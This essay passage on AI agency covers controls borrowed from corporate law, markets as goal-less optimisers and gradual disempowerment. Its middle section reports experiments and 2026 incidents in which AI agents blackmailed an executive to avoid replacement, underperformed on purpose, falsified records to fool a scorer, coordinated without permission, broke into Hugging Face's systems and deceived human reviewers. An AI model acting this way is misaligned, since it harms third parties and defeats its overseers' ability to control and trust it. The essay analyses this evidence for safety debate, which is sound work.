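Rivals still restrain AI agents much as they restrain companies, though competition also has harmful effects. Several developers have models of similar ability, and no agent is so far ahead that it could ignore governments, security teams and everyone else's AI. The critics' point applies to a future system that is far ahead of its rivals. It would also apply if the rivals were less independent than they looked, for example if a bank's agent and the agent checking its work ran on the same model.

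### Controls that need human members

Courts have long had trouble finding someone to blame for what organisations do. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case failed because prosecutors had to show that a senior individual was guilty. List calls this a responsibility gap and thinks the law should hold the company itself responsible. A 2007 Act moved Britain in this direction by letting juries convict a company for the way its senior managers run it.

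List wants similar rules for AI. Regulators would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if the systems could make and act on moral judgments, or if a legal representative took full responsibility for them. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the demand for "moral" AI is too onerous, since there are other ways to check a system's quality, and that agreements to transfer liability are unlikely to close the gap by themselves.

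Liability still works for AI as long as it falls on developers and operators, who have money and reputations to lose. Relying on fines against the AI itself would be a mistake. A fine deters a company because people in it lose bonuses or jobs, but an AI agent has no reason to care about a fine unless it needs the money for something.

Audits can also be applied to AI agents, and in some ways they work better than they do on companies. O'Reilly wants governments to register powerful models and require regular disclosure and auditing, as they do with companies. The program that runs an AI agent can record its actions automatically, whereas the letters that ministers read after 1773 came from the officials they were trying to supervise. Auditors can also put an agent in the same situation a thousand times, which is impossible with a human official like Warren Hastings. But company auditors often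 depend on information from an insider, and an AI agent may have no insiders.

Dividing powers requires more care. A rule that two people must sign a large payment works because the second person has separate interests and might report the first. If both signatures come from copies of one model, whatever persuades one copy to approve a bad payment will probably persuade the other. A different model or a human makes a better second signatory. But independent overseers can be so hostile that they obstruct good decisions along with bad ones, as Hastings's council shows.

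Dissolution is the last resort against a company, and it depends heavily on the cooperation of its human members. The East India Company had commanded more than 200,000 soldiers, yet its directors fought abolition with a petition. They and their officers were British subjects with homes and families in a country whose laws they generally accepted, and most of the staff could keep their jobs under the Crown. Some of the company's European soldiers did protest, but mainly because they wanted a bounty for changing employers. An AI agent has no human members who can accept its deletion and move to another employer, but its operators can still delete it if they control every copy and the machines it runs on.

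## Markets as optimisation without an agent

A market may be a better candidate than a company for something that pursues results no person has chosen. Parliament could summon the East India Company's directors and rewrite their orders, but the world market for tin has no directors. It still gets tin from mines to factories every day and adjusts quickly when a mine floods.

### What prices carry

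In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning and explained how a market works without anyone in charge. A planner would need facts that are scattered among millions of people, he wrote, and many of them concern one place at one moment, such as a half-empty cargo ship or an idle machine. Statistics lose these facts by lumping together things that differ in location and quality.

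Suppose the price of tin rises because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. A cannery doesn't need to know which happened. It responds to the higher price by putting some of its fruit in glass jars, which raises the price of glass, so other users of glass economise too. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, and hardly any of them know why. Hayek compared each producer to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He didn't think the adjustment was ever perfect, and he expected it to work less well where prices were rigid.

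Prices leave out any harm that neither the buyer nor the seller has to pay for, such as the damage that leaded petrol did to children. Prices also reflect what people want only if they can pay for it, so a hungry person with no money has no effect on the price of bread.

### Survival without foresight

Blume and Easley note in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) that most economic models assume firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) asked how much order would remain if firms knew nothing. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago by roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long all the traffic is on that road, and the drivers look as if they had planned well. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic appears there instead, although no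 driver has changed route.

Firms survive if they make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting. The profit need not be the largest possible, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," Alchian writes. Firms then copy whatever the survivors seem to have in common. In his comparison with biology, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

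A long-lived firm may simply have been lucky. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss catches up. The chance that a pair is still playing after *n* tosses is about √(2/(π*n*)). After ten years, or some 105 million tosses, about 80 pairs would still be playing (Alchian says a hundred or so). Someone who saw only the 80 players still ahead might attribute their lead to skill.

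Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that he hasn't changed the size of his workforce. Firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive. The average firm then employs fewer workers per machine, even though no employer decided to replace anyone. Alchian argued that this result doesn't require foresight, though he believed real firms had some.

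### Whether a market has a goal

Adam Smith's phrase "the invisible hand" suggests that somebody is guiding the market. INET's *Markets and Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from an economics institute, says this makes an indifferent process look thoughtful. Consumers as a group usually don't want anything consistent enough to serve as the market's goal, though giving them what they want would be the obvious candidate.

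Suppose Ann spends 10p of every extra pound on coffee and Ben spends 50p. If £100 passes from Ann to Ben, she buys £10 less coffee and he buys £50 more. Together they now buy £40 more than before, although prices and their total income are the same. One consumer with fixed tastes would have bought the same amount as before. Terence Gorman, an Irish economist, worked out in 1953 when this problem disappears. At any given prices, each person's spending on each good must follow a straight line,

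spending = *a* + *b* × income

where *a* can differ from person to person but *b* must be the same for everyone. Moving £100 then removes *b* × £100 of spending in one place and adds it back in another. Studies of household budgets consistently find that real consumers don't meet this condition, so what "consumers" want depends on which of them have the money.

The idea that a market has a goal has some mathematical support. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that, under textbook conditions, a competitive market reaches the same result as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction. But each person's weight depends on their wealth, so if Ann inherits a house, her weight goes up. Because this goal changes whenever wealth changes hands, it describes the market's result more than it explains it.

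Leaded petrol can also be used to apply the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, which is whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. The health warnings of 1925 changed neither the price nor the performance of the fuel, and motorists went on buying it for decades. In the late 1980s the British government taxed unleaded petrol less than leaded, and unleaded rose from almost nothing to about a third of sales by 1990. The tax change did not alter the harm done by a litre of leaded petrol. Drivers and garages adapted to what affected them, but nothing in the market was adapting to the total effect on people's health.

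Alchian's travellers are a harder case. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent if its design process is included, and selection among firms is a kind of design process, since it would produce different firms if different ones were profitable. On that reading, a market steers towards whatever makes money. But it does so by producing variants and eliminating the ones that fail, which is also how bacteria become resistant to a drug. In Alchian's example, the drivers on the wrong roads have to run out of petrol before the others are selected. This kind of selection doesn't choose anything for its expected effect, so it isn't an exception to premise 1.

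### Two grocers and a Sunday

Amir and Beth own the only two grocery shops in a town, and both want Sundays off. If both shops close on Sundays, each owner makes £1,000 a week. Opening on Sunday costs a shop £200 in wages. People buy the same amount of food in a week either way, but a shop that opens alone takes £500 of profit from the other.

| | Beth closes | Beth opens |
|---|---|---|
| **Amir closes** | Amir £1,000, Beth £1,000 | Amir £500, Beth £1,300 |
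| **Amir opens** | Amir £1,300, Beth £500 | Amir £800, Beth £800 |

Amir earns £300 more by opening, whether or not Beth opens. The same is true for her, so both open, and each ends up without a day off and £200 poorer than if both had stayed closed. Shoppers gain some convenience, but both competitors dislike the result. A promise to stay closed wouldn't hold for long, since either could gain £300 by breaking it. The trading programs in the Flash Crash similarly followed rules that made sense to the separate firms running them.

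Suppose there are ten shops, and any shop that closes on Sundays while others open loses £500 to them. Beth is fed up and sells hers. The buyer, like the other nine owners, can earn £500 by closing or at least £800 by opening. If nobody buys the shop, the other nine owners still face that choice. An owner who stays closed on principle may go bankrupt, so the market can remove owners who won't be persuaded to open. Removing owners would end Sunday opening only when a single shop was left, because its owner would have no rival to lose customers to and could save the £200.

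Changing everyone's payoffs at once works much better. In the town with two shops, a £400 fine for Sunday opening would cut the reward for opening alone from £1,300 to £900, less than the £1,000 an owner makes when both close. If the other shop opened, opening would bring in £400, less than the £500 from closing. Both owners would therefore close, whatever they expected the other to do. German law still keeps most shops closed on Sundays.

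### When the market no longer needs people

*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, a short forum post, argues from the example of markets. They produce far more than unorganised people could, their output grows exponentially, they are hard to align, and nobody fully understands them. Since people have lived with markets for centuries, the post concludes that these features aren't enough to make AI a threat to human existence. That follows, but throughout those centuries markets also couldn't run without people.

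*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a machine-learning conference paper, starts from this dependence. People influence the economy and the state openly, by shopping and voting, but also by being needed. Employers have to pay people to get work done, and firms make what people want because they can spend those wages on it. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, who can strike, emigrate or mutiny, so rulers have a reason to keep them fairly content. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, employers would have less reason to pay people, and rulers would have less reason to keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, and they think it could become permanent without any sudden takeover.

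This can happen without any AI seeking power. A firm that replaces its staff is in Amir's position on a Sunday, because a rival that replaces its own staff first can undercut it. As in Alchian's example of higher wages, it can happen even if no firm replaces anyone, as long as firms with fewer employees survive more often. Prices would still work as Hayek described, but they would carry less and less information about what most people want.

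Suppose wages fall from £60 to £10 of every £100 of income while the economy grows sixfold. For every £100 of original income, workers would still have £60, but the other bidders for land and electricity would have £540, up from £40. Workers could originally outbid everyone else combined, but would now have one-ninth of the others' spending power. Whether workers were worse off would depend largely on how the prices of things that AI cannot make more of had changed.

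Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's work. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked individual countries over long periods and found no such effect in general. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence partly supports the worry that rulers with another source of income neglect their citizens, but doesn't show that they inevitably do.

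The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from AI could lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that depended on their taxes would find it hard to refuse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) analyses a version in which AI-made material also comes to shape culture, and an efficient state run largely by AI leaves citizens no way to take part. INET's essay adds that managers' duty to shareholders would prevent them from switching off a profitable, lawful AI system. This is exaggerated, because American courts usually defer to directors who can give a business reason for forgoing profit. Technological momentum is a more likely obstacle, since a firm whose staff no longer know how to do the work without AI can't easily go back.

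*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not caused by any single agent. In one of its pathways, AI displaces workers until people cannot afford basic necessities. The suggested remedies are managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met, neither of which involves finding a misbehaving AI.

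### Objections

Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their livelihoods organise, vote and protest, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. History supports him to some extent, as people have often forced governments to restrict a technology. But strikes work because employers need the strikers, so the disagreement is partly about whether people will resist while they can still withhold something that matters. Resistance is also harder between countries, because no government can make every country slow its use of AI the way a town council can make every shop close on Sundays.

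*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the premise that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. It cites Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's study of 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002, in which majorities generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions satisfy human preferences to some degree and that AI threatens this. The study may even strengthen their case, because if votes achieve so little by themselves, people may owe more of their influence to being needed than they realise.

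Others think aligned AI would solve the problem. If AI systems did what people wanted, and people didn't want to be disempowered, the systems would help prevent it. The LessWrong discussion *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* includes the suggestion that a world in which AI did more than 99 per cent of everything could be acceptable if the AI followed human wishes, and a warning that deception or slow misalignment could spoil it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects disempowerment even if developers align AI to a given user, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power.

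The grocers example shows where the two sides disagree. A perfectly loyal AI would correctly advise Amir to open on Sunday, and Beth's would advise her to do the same, because loyalty to each owner doesn't change the payoffs. Such systems might help by making it easier to negotiate an agreement and check that everyone was keeping it. An AI aligned with everybody's interests could do more, but a firm would have to choose it over one that served only the firm. Critics also point out that as long as AI systems obey their owners, some people remain in charge, so removing the last of them would require ordinary misalignment. I think this is right, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who isn't an owner.

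### The market in bootleg alcohol

Markets look most like opponents when a government bans something that people want to buy. During Prohibition, American officials had manufacturers put more poison in industrial alcohol, and bootleggers hired chemists to remove it. After Al Capone went to prison in 1932, other suppliers kept selling. The market therefore kept supplying alcohol by new means when the authorities blocked the old ones, which is part of what an exception to premise 1 would have to do.

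But this outcome came from people's choices. Drinkers wanted alcohol, bootleggers wanted money, and both could anticipate what the police would do. Nobody was planning for the market as a whole. When Prohibition ended in 1933, legal brewers and distillers took most of the trade, and there was no market-wide effort to bring the ban back.

Markets are thus a precedent for outcomes that go against human interests with no agent behind them. Gradual disempowerment would be such an outcome, and a government that waited for signs of hostile intent in an AI system before acting could miss it. Markets tell us less about deliberate resistance, however. The British government publicly announced its lower tax on unleaded petrol, and the tax still worked, because a market is not an agent that could use the announcement to plan against it.

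## What AI agents have done against their operators' wishes

Unlike a market, an AI agent has an operator it can disobey, who gives it instructions and can switch it off. By October 2026 there was plenty of evidence about how agents act when their instructions get in the way of a goal. This evidence bears directly on premise 2, that advanced AI may pursue goals of its own, but how far it supports the premise depends largely on what people had told the agents to do.

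Yuval Noah Harari's favourite stories include one about GPT-4, an OpenAI model, which he told to American television audiences in 2024. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. It went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and tricked a worker into solving the puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. Nautilus' *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares this with the researchers' transcripts. The researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human, and had given it a Taskrabbit account, a credit card and a false name. They also operated the website for it and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. Only the excuse about eyesight was GPT-4's own, and that lie was at most a small sub-goal of the goal people had given it.

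### The blackmail experiment

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). The researchers put a model in charge of email at an invented company and, in the main version, told it to promote American competitiveness. The model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal, and that he was having an affair. The researchers did not switch off any safeguards, but they deliberately left the model few ways other than blackmail to prevent its replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent.

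When the models faced neither replacement nor a conflict of goals, they hardly ever resorted to blackmail. This suggests that blackmail was a sub-goal, a way of continuing the assigned work. But some models also blackmailed the executive when they faced replacement without any conflict of goals. The assigned work did not require that, so they may have learned a tendency to preserve themselves during training, perhaps from the many stories in which computers do so. In one test, explicitly telling the models not to use personal information as leverage reduced the rate of blackmail from 96 to 37 per cent, which means they still disobeyed the instruction in more than a third of cases.

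Critics doubt that such a contrived story reveals much. The researchers had given the model a secret, a deadline and a victim, and a system trained to continue text might predict where the plot was heading. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research of this kind with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human motives into the apes' behavior.

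Gomez (2025) repeated the experiment with ten models in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*. She gave the models a channel for reporting concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, and the average blackmail rate fell from about 39 per cent to about 1 per cent. A model that put its survival above everything else would have had less reason to trust the review. The result fits better with a model that uses whatever option seems available, although a model that was scheming cautiously and thought the review might succeed would also be expected to behave this way.

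### Models that recognise a test

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 6 per cent of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This ability to recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, much as Volkswagen's low emissions in laboratory tests were poor evidence of what its cars emitted on the road.

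In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model found a document saying that a model that did too well in chemistry would not be released, and it then gave some wrong answers on purpose. Nobody had asked it to get itself released, so getting released was either a sub-goal or a goal it had acquired in training.

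The researchers then trained o3 to consult a short set of rules against covert action before it acted. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added such remarks to its written reasoning, and more common when they removed them. The model's recognition of tests therefore explains part of the improvement, though probably not all.

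Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released the same month. The model hardly ever used blackmail, but it often wrote that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

These experiments show that models can change their behaviour according to who appears to be watching, which at least resembles strategic adaptation. They do not show what an agent would do when it can reach real systems, but several developers learned this by accident in 2026.

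### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons towards an action.

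The test, ExploitGym, has 898 hacking tasks. In each one, an agent has to break into a target program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Agents were told to use one particular flaw in the program and that they would fail if they used any other approach. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also ran the agents without the system prompts and automatic reviews that it uses in its products. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

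Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not produce the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22 per cent, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Impossible tasks help show whether an agent's goal is to do the task as instructed or to get a passing score, because these goals usually lead to the same behaviour when a task is possible. An agent with the first goal would have reported that the task could not be done, but these agents looked for another way to get a passing score. Moving the coin in CoinRun similarly separated two goals that had led to the same behaviour.

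OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave notes for the others on an internal service, and it asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The first agent gave its notes to a second agent that had the same task and more time left, and the second agent went on to send hundreds of assignments. Agents could call for a hold or a veto on each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to use cryptographic signatures.

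The agents soon worked out what the flags were. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so they put most of their effort into fooling it. Agents falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and as far as METR could tell, these were all small trials. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

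On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code, using login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in the company's software. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been active on the message board for several hours.

### Why the agents joined the attack

OpenAI reported that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents wrote down when they joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30. METR's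 investigators had no time to check the classification carefully and thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. On either account, nearly all the agents expected the attack to help them or other agents pass the test.

The transcripts contradict the claim in an early Fortune (2026) report that the AI did not know it was hacking, though the report also said it was just completing a task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server", meaning that Hugging Face was off limits. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

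Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and a third vetoed this as social engineering, although both were working from a computer that agents had broken into. Across all the transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking, and none that did. Some wrote that reporting was not their task, or that they had nobody to report to. Gomez's result suggests that an obvious way to report problems might have helped.

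Some agents sacrificed their own chances, which is harder to explain. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information about the scorer. Most of the agents recruited for these experiments had little time left, and recruiters sometimes pressed them hard. One agent that still had plenty of time also gave in, after writing that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag too early, but an agent that cares only about its own task would still gain nothing by helping strangers with theirs.

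The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so the report may present the agents' reasons too favorably. OpenAI also removed some details before publication, but METR says the redactions were not important to its conclusions.

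### What training had rewarded

OpenAI investigated how the behaviour arose, which METR did not do. It found that agents cheated increasingly often during the research model's training, and that the scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer and changed the time directly, and training rewarded that too.

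By mid-May, agents working on problems unrelated to hacking had begun leaving notes for one another. One could not reach a protein database it needed, so it left a message asking others to upload the file. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams using a tool it provided, and thinks they generalised from this to improvised channels. Unauthorised communication did not become much more common as training continued, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, increased sharply.

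On 6 July OpenAI replaced the internal service and erased all the messages on it. Testing resumed the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents, which could not have read the old messages, had set up a message board again. The tendency must therefore have come from the model's parameters or the situation the agents faced, and not just from one agent's notes influencing the next.

The attack involved at least three of the four kinds of goal. People gave the agents the task, and getting into Hugging Face was a very indirect sub-goal. The agents' readiness to settle for a passing score obtained by any means, and perhaps their readiness to help other agents, look like goals acquired by accident in training. The agents also persisted for days in what they knew was forbidden, which is part of the fourth kind, but nobody at OpenAI told them to stop then because the company did not discover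 what was happening until 19 July.

### Tests in Britain and at Anthropic

Later that month, agents being tested by the British government's AI Security Institute also went beyond what they were meant to do. The institute had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to measure how well they could attack computer systems. The agents worked on two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute examined 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

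In the worst case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* repeats a report that the agent pressed the project's human reviewers and their AI tools to run the code. When people questioned its actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under another identity. The person in charge of the project rejected the code, and the institute knew of no harm. At Hugging Face, agents had mostly tried to deceive automatic checks, with only a few weak signs of hiding from people. Here an agent tried to deceive a person and changed its story when the person became suspicious, which is strategic adaptation. The agent was apparently still trying to solve the challenge, so this too was a sub-goal.

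It is less clear how far the agents disobeyed. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute admitted it had not explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. OpenAI, however, said that its model had used the internet in ways that the test prompt prohibited. The prompt may have ruled out some uses without covering everything the agents tried. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the institute accepts that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour. But an agent does not need a specific rule against lying to strangers to know that its operators would object, and this one altered records, which suggests that it expected somebody to object.

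Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests since April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the tests had been set up wrongly and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. By itself this is weaker evidence for premise 2, because an agent told to attack a practice target may attack real computers without disobeying anyone if people connect it to them by mistake. The evidence would be stronger if the agent realised that the computers were real.

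Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* counts a fourth company hacked by Anthropic's models and three hacked by Google's Gemini in experiments, so the behaviour is not limited to one developer's models. Nearly all these cases, however, come from tests in which people had asked the agents to hack something. They are better evidence of how agents overstep the limits of a hacking task than of how often an agent booking trains would start to hack.

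### Three readings of the same behaviour

On the first reading, the agents pursued ends that nobody had given them. The agents at OpenAI knew that their operators had authorised only the target program, but they attacked another company without being told to, and in some cases gave up their own task to help others. However, nearly everything they did was meant to improve somebody's score, which counts against this reading. Although the company they broke into had valuable data and computers, METR describes them searching for clues about a marking scheme.

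The second reading is that the agents pursued an assigned task too far after people had removed the safeguards. The article in Homeland Security News Wire, by a scholar of technology law, argues that software will try every option if nobody specifies its limits, and that computer scientists have known this for decades. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) blames the human handlers for encouraging the behaviour and then ceasing to pay attention. OpenAI's timeline partly supports this. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on duty traced it to agents taking the hacking test but said there was no need to stop them.

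The strongest evidence for the second reading comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards. The company gave agents the same hacking tasks with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products, and their tendency to attack computers outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. As argued at the start, misbehaviour that disappeared when testers reworded the instructions would count against premise 2, and this result comes close to that. But the results are preliminary, and they come from OpenAI, whose products they make look safer. The agents might also have behaved better because they took the familiar prompt as a sign of closer supervision.

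This reading's claim that nobody had specified the limits is hard to reconcile with ExploitGym's instructions, which allowed only one method. The agents discussed that restriction at length before trying to get around it. The Los Angeles Times' description of the agents as still under their handlers' control also doesn't fit the facts very well. OpenAI could have switched them off at any moment, but for eleven days it did not know it needed to.

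The philosopher Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and the Oxford student Nobel Suhendra offer a third reading. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer 2026) argues that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a system with general intelligence that carries out a command so literally that it ruins everything else. Truly general intelligence, they say, includes the ability to step back when a plan meets obstacles and ask whether it still makes sense. People who do this take responsibility for their plans. Language models cannot, they argue, because they are "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the text so far has started. On this view, blackmail and hacking show the limits of the models' generality.

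This theory fits the blackmail experiment fairly well, since the researchers had written most of the plot. It also fits the agents that found many others attacking Hugging Face and joined in with hardly any deliberation. But other agents at least seemed to reflect on what they were doing. Many worked out that their task was impossible, some asked whether the attack was ethical, and one refused to take part. Archer and Suhendra could answer that a character's doubts are also part of a plot, but that would make their theory hard to test, because any sign of reflection would count as storytelling.

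A person can also reflect on a plan and carry on with it. A Volkswagen engineer called the emissions software pure cheating, and his colleagues installed it anyway. A system that is able to question its goal can likewise decide to keep it. Archer and Suhendra agree that the models are dangerous whether or not they are rogue, and their diagnosis would do little to reassure Hugging Face.

### What would tell the readings apart

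Testers could check whether agents have a goal that doesn't depend on the task by ending the task early. They could wait until agents were looking for ways to cheat, then tell them that their scores were final and the task was closed. Agents that had merely pursued the task too far should stop. If agents carried on, or left instructions for others to carry on, that would be evidence of a separate goal. The agents at OpenAI that gave up their own chances to help others hint at such a goal, but their task was still open, and the agents they helped were taking the same test.

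The testers would need many runs. If an agent stopped in all 300 independent runs, it could still carry on in up to about 1 per cent of cases, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (3 divided by the number of runs). At that rate, about 12 of 1,200 agents would carry on, and at OpenAI a single coordinator gave work to hundreds of agents.

Researchers could also vary the instructions and the supervision separately. If the second reading is right, clear limits should prevent most of the misbehaviour even when an agent has good reason to believe that nobody is watching. If agents respected the limits only when they believed they were being watched, that would support the first reading. Evaluation awareness makes this experiment difficult, because the agent has to believe that it is unobserved while researchers observe it. Records of ordinary work may be more useful than tests, as they were with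 Volkswagen's cars.

If misbehaviour marks the limit of a model's generality, as Archer and Suhendra theorise, it should instead become rarer as models get better at noticing that a plan has stopped making sense. OpenAI's data are slight evidence against this, because agents that were allowed to work longer had more time to reconsider, yet they were no more likely to give up and more likely to join the message board. But the extra time also gave them more chances to come across the board, so a proper test would compare models of different ability on the same broken tasks for the same length of time.

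The Decoder reports that METR has called for fuller investigations of the July attack, to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's own inquiry did not cover these questions or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

The evidence so far shows that AI agents pursue sub-goals their operators have not approved, including some the agents know are forbidden. It also shows that large numbers of agents can coordinate without permission, and that agents try to deceive automatic checks and, in at least one case, a person. Some tendencies carry over between tasks. OpenAI's models improvised ways to communicate and cheat both when they were hacking and when they were looking for a protein file.

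A tendency of this sort is not yet a lasting goal. A student who cheats in every exam has a habit, but his goal each time is to pass that exam. Nobody has documented an agent that kept pursuing the same goal across unrelated tasks after its operators had closed the original task and told it to stop. Premise 2 is only that advanced AI *may* have goals of its own, and the incidents of 2026 make that more plausible. Most of the support comes from sub-goals, which are a borderline case, and from a few habits that training had rewarded by mistake.

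## Whether people can and will keep AI as a tool

A language model becomes an agent only if somebody connects it to software tools, gives it passwords and decides how long to leave it running. People could refuse to grant this autonomy. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on such decisions, since they reached the internet through a proxy meant to isolate them, according to Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*. Whether AI remains a tool therefore depends partly on whether people choose to limit its autonomy, and on whether those who do can keep to that choice.

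### Why tools turn into agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could avoid much of the danger by building what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought developers could build the tool first and examine its plans before anyone carried them out.

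Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that people can check a route because they understand roads and know what they want from a journey, but they can't check a plan whose consequences they don't understand. He added that a program summarising a ten-thousand-step plan has to leave out most of the steps, and the reader won't know whether it left out the dangerous ones.

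The writer Gwern Branwen objected in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will turn tools into agents because agents are more useful. Carrying out a tool's advice takes the user time and money. Agents can also become better at thinking, because they can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a problem. A coding agent can run its program and read the error message, which a chatbot can't see until a user pastes it in.

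Suppose a job takes 200 steps and an agent spends five seconds on each. Alone, it finishes in about 17 minutes. If a person spends a minute approving each step, the job takes more than three and a half hours, and at £30 an hour the approvals cost £100. An employer who cares only about money will drop them when

*s* > *λ* × *p* × *L*

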